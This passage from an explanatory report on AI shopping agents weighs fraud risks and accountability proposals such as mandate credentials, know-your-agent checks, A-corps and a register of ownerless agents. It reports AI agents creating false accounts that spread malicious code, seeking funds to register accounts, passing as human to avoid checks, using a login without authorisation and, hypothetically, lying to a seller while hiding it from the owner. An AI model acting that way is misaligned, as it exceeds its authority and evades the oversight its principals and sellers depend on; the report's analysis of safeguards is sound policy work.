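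Cost limits the number of attempts too. If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, it takes 20 attempts on average to get one account. At $20 an attempt, the account costs $400, as much as the pump. A thief wouldn't do this to steal one pump, though he might if the account came with $5,000 of credit. AI makes filling in forms very cheap, but the applicant may still have to pay for other things. Inc. Russia reports that when Mythos 5 was trying to register for email accounts, some services required a phone number, and it looked for money to pay for one.

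### Keeping the account until the pump arrives

To buy a pump, an agent using a stolen or invented identity has to open an account and keep it open until the seller has shipped the pump. That gives the bank, the seller and any victim time to notice that something is wrong, and an American bank may still be finishing its identity checks.

Monitoring accounts after they open can greatly reduce the chance that a false application leads to a delivery. Suppose again that 5 per cent of false applications succeed, but only one in five of the resulting accounts lasts long enough to receive goods. Each application then has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a delivery. With 100 independent applications, the chance of at least one delivery is 63 per cent. With five, it is about 5 per cent. A fallible check, a limit on attempts and imperfect monitoring can therefore make a delivery unlikely when combined,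 even though none of them would be enough alone.

The false accounts that agents created in 2026 attracted attention because they were spreading malicious code, which other people could inspect. GitHub suspended the ones in AISI's exercise, and the PyPI package was gone in an hour and a half, much less time than it usually takes to deliver a coolant pump. But an order for a pump looks like any other order, so a false account that placed one might attract less attention. Quick removal also doesn't always prevent the harm, since 15 systems installed the package in those 90 minutes.

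The time available to catch a false buyer also depends on how he pays. If the seller gives him thirty days' credit, the pump might arrive on the third day, but the seller wouldn't see a missed payment until the thirtieth. Closing the account then would prevent another order, but the pump would already be gone. If he uses a hijacked card, the real cardholder may see the charge within hours, perhaps before the seller has packed the pump. A thief who opened a card account in someone else's name would have longer, because that person wouldn't receive the statements.

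A buyer who invents a person and pays in full could go undetected longest. He causes no loss, has no victim to complain, and may look to the bank like a model customer, so monitoring for unpaid bills and disputed charges would miss him. The argument that a false account must survive until delivery is therefore fairly strong against thieves, but much weaker against someone who has money and only wants to hide who is buying. This is a particular problem when the goods are dangerous, because the seller and the bank could both be satisfied with the transaction.

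A rented server is useful only while the account stays open, whereas a pump keeps working after the seller closes the buyer's account. An agent that used a false identity to rent a server would therefore have to avoid detection for as long as it wanted to keep running. Transformer reports that AISI has doubts about self-replication in real conditions partly because models have difficulty gaining and keeping access to new computing resources.

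A buyer can invent a name, but the pump still has to be delivered to a real address. Even the North Korean workers who used stolen names needed Christina Chapman's house for their laptops. If investigators learn of a false order before it arrives, they can wait to see who takes the parcel in. If they learn of it a month later, they may find only a stranger who was paid $40 to collect a box and remembers where he left it.

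## Would identity credentials for AI agents close the gap?

A seller who receives an order for a coolant pump sees a typed name and usually can't tell whether the person named sent the agent. Several researchers and companies want AI agents to carry proof of whom they act for, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. Someone has to verify who a person or company is, much as a bank does, and then link that identity to a particular agent or its actions.

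An agent could be linked to more than one party. At a larger firm, an employee might give it instructions, a manager might review its orders and the firm might pay, so all three could bear some responsibility. The seller wouldn't necessarily see their names. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them if there were a legal claim, as internet providers can identify a customer during a criminal investigation.

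The link also has to be hard to remove or fake. Someone can strip an identifying label from an agent's messages, and may be able to remove a watermark too, so the more detailed proposals rely on digital signatures, as Google's payment mandates do.

### A credential for the pump order

*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), describes how such a credential might work for businesses. GLEIF oversees an international system of identification codes for companies and other organisations. A company can use the digital version of this system to prove that a particular person holds a post such as chief financial officer. The paper proposes adding an agent mandate credential, a signed record of what an agent may do for the company.

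Suppose the workshop is a company with one of these codes, and its owner is its managing director. A pump order could then go through these steps:

1. An approved issuer verifies the company and the owner's post, and provides a digital credential for each.
2. The owner signs a mandate for her agent. It may buy machine parts from two named suppliers, for up to $400 an order, until the end of December.
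3. The agent finds a pump for $390 and submits the payment instruction with all three credentials: the company's, the owner's and its own.
4. The payment provider checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the order with its limits. Separate software checks things that can change from day to day, such as whether the supplier has come under sanctions.
5. The provider makes the payment. A signed record of the agent's action goes into a log, where later tampering would show.
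6. If the owner stops trusting the agent, she revokes its mandate, and its next order fails.

These checks would stop the $4,000 compressor and the order for 40 pumps, because both exceed $400. They wouldn't stop a pump that costs $390 but doesn't fit the machine. Google's signed mandates can set similar limits, but GLEIF's chain of credentials also identifies the officer who set them and the company she acted for.

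Revocation might not take effect at once. Checking every credential for every payment costs money, so a provider may rely on recent results. If it refreshes them once an hour, a revoked agent could keep buying for up to an hour. GLEIF leaves open who should bear the loss, and whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to another agent. A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is still running in the form the owner approved, since an agent can still present a genuine mandate after a prompt injection.

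### Know your agent

A broader set of proposals is called know your agent, or KYA, after banks' duty to know their customers. Ayers argues in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that KYA checks should establish who and what the agent is, confirm what it may do and for whom, keep someone accountable for each action, and monitor the agent afterwards. Ayers runs Socure, a company developing such checks, and the Forum published the article as his own view.

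Monitoring matters because a purchase may involve more software than the agent the owner chose. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that an agent may rely on one company's model, another's data and a third's wallet. Knowing who authorised the agent at the start therefore doesn't show that every important step stayed within the owner's instructions.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that there is also a legal gap. Current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise it. For example, an office manager with no power to spend the firm's money could still give an agent a working login. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent, linking it to at least one identified legal person, and having software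 check its actions against machine-readable legal terms as it acts.

GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed agents' payments through their own schemes since December 2025. Their tokens connect an agent to a cardholder, but only for card payments. GLEIF's own credential is still a draft, described in a working paper that doesn't necessarily represent its official position. Nobody has defined the credential's data format or the standard interface that payment providers would need to check it.

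The existing laws closest to these proposals concern disclosure. The EU's AI Act has rules on telling people when they are interacting with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues think agent identifiers could help companies comply. Arbel and colleagues cite a California law against deception by bots. Neither law makes a shopping agent prove whom it acts for. In February 2026 WE BUILD, a consortium whose members include Bosch and Visa Europe, proposed extending the EU's planned digital wallets for businesses to AI agents, but offered no technical design. Blycha and colleagues, writing in November, still treat a legal registry of agents as something for governments to set up.

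### Giving the agent something to lose

All of these proposals aim at what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link between an AI's actions and a human principal. They think the law will also need thick identity, which means telling AI agents apart. They define an agent as a group of AI processes that keep pursuing the same goals. To buy a pump, the workshop's agent might start ten copies of itself, consult another company's model and shut most of the copies down an hour later. Thin identity only requires tracing all of this to the owner, while thick identity requires knowing which of those processes belong together, so that a penalty for cheating the seller affects the ones that planned it.

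They argue that penalties for humans are not enough because the human often can't prevent the harm. They compare this to a hypothetical law under which only Walmart, and never the employee, could be liable if an employee murdered people. Walmart can choose and supervise its staff, but the employee knows what he is planning and can simply decide not to do it. The workshop's owner is in a position like Walmart's. Suppose her agent gets a discount by falsely telling the seller that the workshop is a charity, and doesn't tell her. She could have caught the lie only by reading every message, so fining her would do little to prevent the next one.

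Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run, to give the agent itself something to lose. The owner would register the company in her own name and put in, say, $5,000. An AI manager would hold a master key and use it to issue limited tokens to other AI systems, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Sellers could look up the company in a public registry and check within milliseconds whether a token covered the order. The company could not later object that one of its AI systems had exceeded its instructions. If the seller won a claim over the false discount, the court would take money that the agents needed for their goals, including money for the computing power they run on.

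They expect this to produce thick identity without anyone having to count the AI systems inside. A sensible manager would share its key only with systems that have the same goals, because others could spend the company's money on something else. A company whose manager chose badly would run out of money, so the surviving companies would mostly behave like single agents with consistent aims.

This prediction comes from economic reasoning and assumes that agents plan ahead and avoid losing resources. An agent that exists only to buy one pump might have no use for the company's money afterwards. The owner can also withdraw the money, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, which would leave the agent with less to protect. Badly run companies would fail only after causing losses, some of them to sellers.

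Owners would normally risk only what they had put in, as with Delaware's proposed AI-run companies. A court could make an owner pay if she had given the company too little money or directed the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary, but they prefer to start with limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps.

### Agents with no owner

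An A-corp must have an identifiable human owner, unlike the memberless companies that Bayern proposed. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, proposes registering ownerless agents too. Under his plan, an agent with a human user would carry an identifier traceable to that person, while an ownerless agent would have its own. If an ownerless agent committed a crime, legitimate businesses could refuse to deal with it, and its assets could be frozen.

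Ball doesn't welcome such agents, but he thinks they are inevitable. He reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release them. He argues that a ban would shut harmless agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. With a register, an agent that could support itself lawfully would have a reason to do so. Ball would still restrict what it could buy, giving houses as an example, and he wants considerable friction whenever an ownerless agent tries to affect the physical world. Such an agent might buy web data easily but have difficulty buying a coolant pump.

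The register could help people escape responsibility. Someone could set up an agent to run risky errands, register it as ownerless and deny any connection with it. Sellers would have an identifier but nobody to sue. They could recover money only if the authorities had frozen some and had the power to pay it out.

Blacklisting would be difficult too. If the identifier belongs to a single copy of an agent, the agent can start another copy and register that one. Ball considers attaching the identifier to the underlying model instead, so that crimes by some copies would count against every ownerless copy. A blacklist would then be harder to escape, but it would shut out copies that had done nothing wrong. Registration would also help lawful ownerless agents earn money and buy more computing power. This is a serious drawback if, as Ball believes, the rise of such agents could go very badly for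 humans.

He admits there is much he doesn't know, including how many such agents could support themselves and how many would turn to crime. He says that nobody is close to building the register, and that a project led by the US government would probably fail because the government lacks competence and Americans distrust federal identification schemes. One reader rejected the premise in a comment, accusing AI companies of describing something as inevitable when they could choose to stop it.

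The proposals would improve different parts of accountability, even if agents and sellers used them exactly as intended:

| Proposal | What it would connect | Tests it would improve | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding (Chan and colleagues) | An agent's actions to a verified person or company | Traceable, and attributable if the link records who authorised the action | General concept |
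| KYA (Ayers) | An agent to its principal and its permissions | Traceable and attributable | Companies are developing checks |
| Agent mandate credential (GLEIF) | An agent to an officer of a company, with limits | Traceable and attributable | Draft |
| Legal registration (Blycha and colleagues) | An agent to legal persons and machine-readable terms | Traceable and attributable | Proposal |
| A-corp (Arbel and colleagues) | An AI's actions to a company and its human owners | Traceable, and answerable up to the company's money | Proposal that needs new law |
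| Ball's register, for agents with a user | An agent to its human user | Traceable | Outline |
| Ball's register, for ownerless agents | An agent to its own record | None in full, though frozen assets might cover some losses | Outline |

Revoking an agent's credential would also give people a quick way to stop it, which is part of making someone answerable. But a credential would not enable a principal with no money to pay, nor would it bring a principal in another country before a court.

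### Agents that pass for human

A seller can check an agent's credentials only if it knows that an agent is buying. If the workshop's agent uses the owner's browser and login, the purchase looks to the seller like the owner's own. Arbel and colleagues would impose no new checks on people who do their own shopping, so an agent could avoid the checks by posing as a person. Amazon says that Perplexity's agent shopped on its site without identifying itself as AI.

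The agent that used a former apprentice's login did not have his authorization, so a seller that required identity credentials would have turned it away. A seller that also accepted ordinary passwords would have let it in through the usual login page.

Sellers can't reliably detect undeclared agents. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs often fail. A seller could instead look for customers who act faster than people do, but an agent can slow down. The seller also can't demand an identifier from all software, because ordinary programs don't have one.

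One answer is to reward agents for declaring themselves. A seller could offer agents with a credential a separate channel with simpler pages and higher request limits. Chan and colleagues warn that this may need to happen soon, because agents could become good enough at using ordinary websites not to need a special channel. Even with such a channel, a buyer who wants to hide would probably give up the faster service.

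Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to present credentials for economically significant actions, and businesses to verify them. They doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, partly because some sellers would rather not know who their customers are, since a seller that doesn't ask can't be blamed for what it would have learned. Under their proposal, a seller that failed to check an agent might share liability for the harm the agent caused.

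That would penalize sellers for deliberate ignorance, but an agent could still fool a careful seller. If the law held the seller liable even then, the seller would have a reason to ask every customer, including humans, for proof of identity.

### A valid credential in the wrong name

Suppose Alexander Travis, the soldier who lent his identity to overseas workers, had signed a mandate for an AI agent instead. The credential would have been valid because his name was real. It would have correctly shown that he had authorised the agent, but not who was telling it what to buy. Ayers accepts this limit, writing that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the human or company identity it is based on, and that without reliable checks on customers "even the strongest KYA framework collapses".

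A principal can hide behind a company in the same way. GLEIF's credentials could prove that a company exists and that its director signed a mandate, but a company whose director signs for a fee would pass both checks. An A-corp's registered owner would have to be an identifiable human, but that person could also be a nominee.

Credentials could leave the victim of a theft worse off. If a thief copies the key that the workshop's agent signs with, his orders will carry genuine signatures. The owner would then have to dispute cryptographic evidence, whereas before she could point out that anyone can type a name into a form. The consequences would be especially harsh for an A-corp, because Arbel and colleagues would treat anything signed with a valid key as the company's own act.

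The issuers may also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, probably because the operators of dubious websites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Issuers of agent credentials would also be tempted to skip checks if they were paid by the people whose identities they had to check.

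Credentials would still help somewhat against lent and stolen names. A lasting identifier could link one agent's orders across many sellers, so a seller that discovered fraud could warn the others. The issuer could then revoke the credential for all of them, instead of leaving each seller to close the agent's account separately. Ayers also wants governments to remove legal barriers to sharing information about fraud, and to verify the person as well as the document. These measures would shorten the time a false name stayed useful, but they might not deter a thief who needed only one delivery.

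### Privacy and people without documents

The same lasting identifier would let sellers link an honest customer's purchases. A woman whose agent buys her a book about divorce, a new phone and a suitcase might not want anyone to connect the three, even if her name stayed hidden. Leaks would add to the danger. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use records of agents' activity to pick out valuable targets, then hide malicious instructions on websites those agents often visit. They add that losing anonymity can threaten people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

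Supporters of credentials disagree about how much a seller should see. Ball wants everyone involved in a transaction to be able to see whose agent it is, though he would protect anonymous speech and let people prove they are human without giving their names. Arbel and colleagues would normally show the seller only which A-corp it was dealing with, and reveal the human's name if investigators needed it. They compare this to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows the customer. But they also want changes in an A-corp's ownership to be recorded publicly, so a seller might be able to look up the owner.

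Identity checks also exclude people. Someone without identity papers can buy a pump with cash today, but could not send an agent to buy one if agents needed credentials that depended on a bank-style check. Arbel and colleagues point out that people who buy things themselves would face the same checks as they do now. This is a good answer while agents are only a convenience, but it would be weaker if sellers reserved their best prices for agents, or if sellers that couldn't tell agents from people asked everybody for proof. A credential that showed only that its holder was human would protect privacy, but its issuer might ask for the same documents.

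Limiting the checks to risky purchases would reduce both problems. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version of their scheme that would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Ball thinks that people probably shouldn't be able to order synthetic DNA or rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Sellers of these goods could check every buyer, so they wouldn't have to work out which ones were agents. People without documents could still buy ordinary goods, and most shoppers would keep the privacy they have now.

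Ordinary purchases would then be no easier to trace than before, and someone who built dangerous equipment from ordinary pumps, hoses and tanks might never have to show identification.
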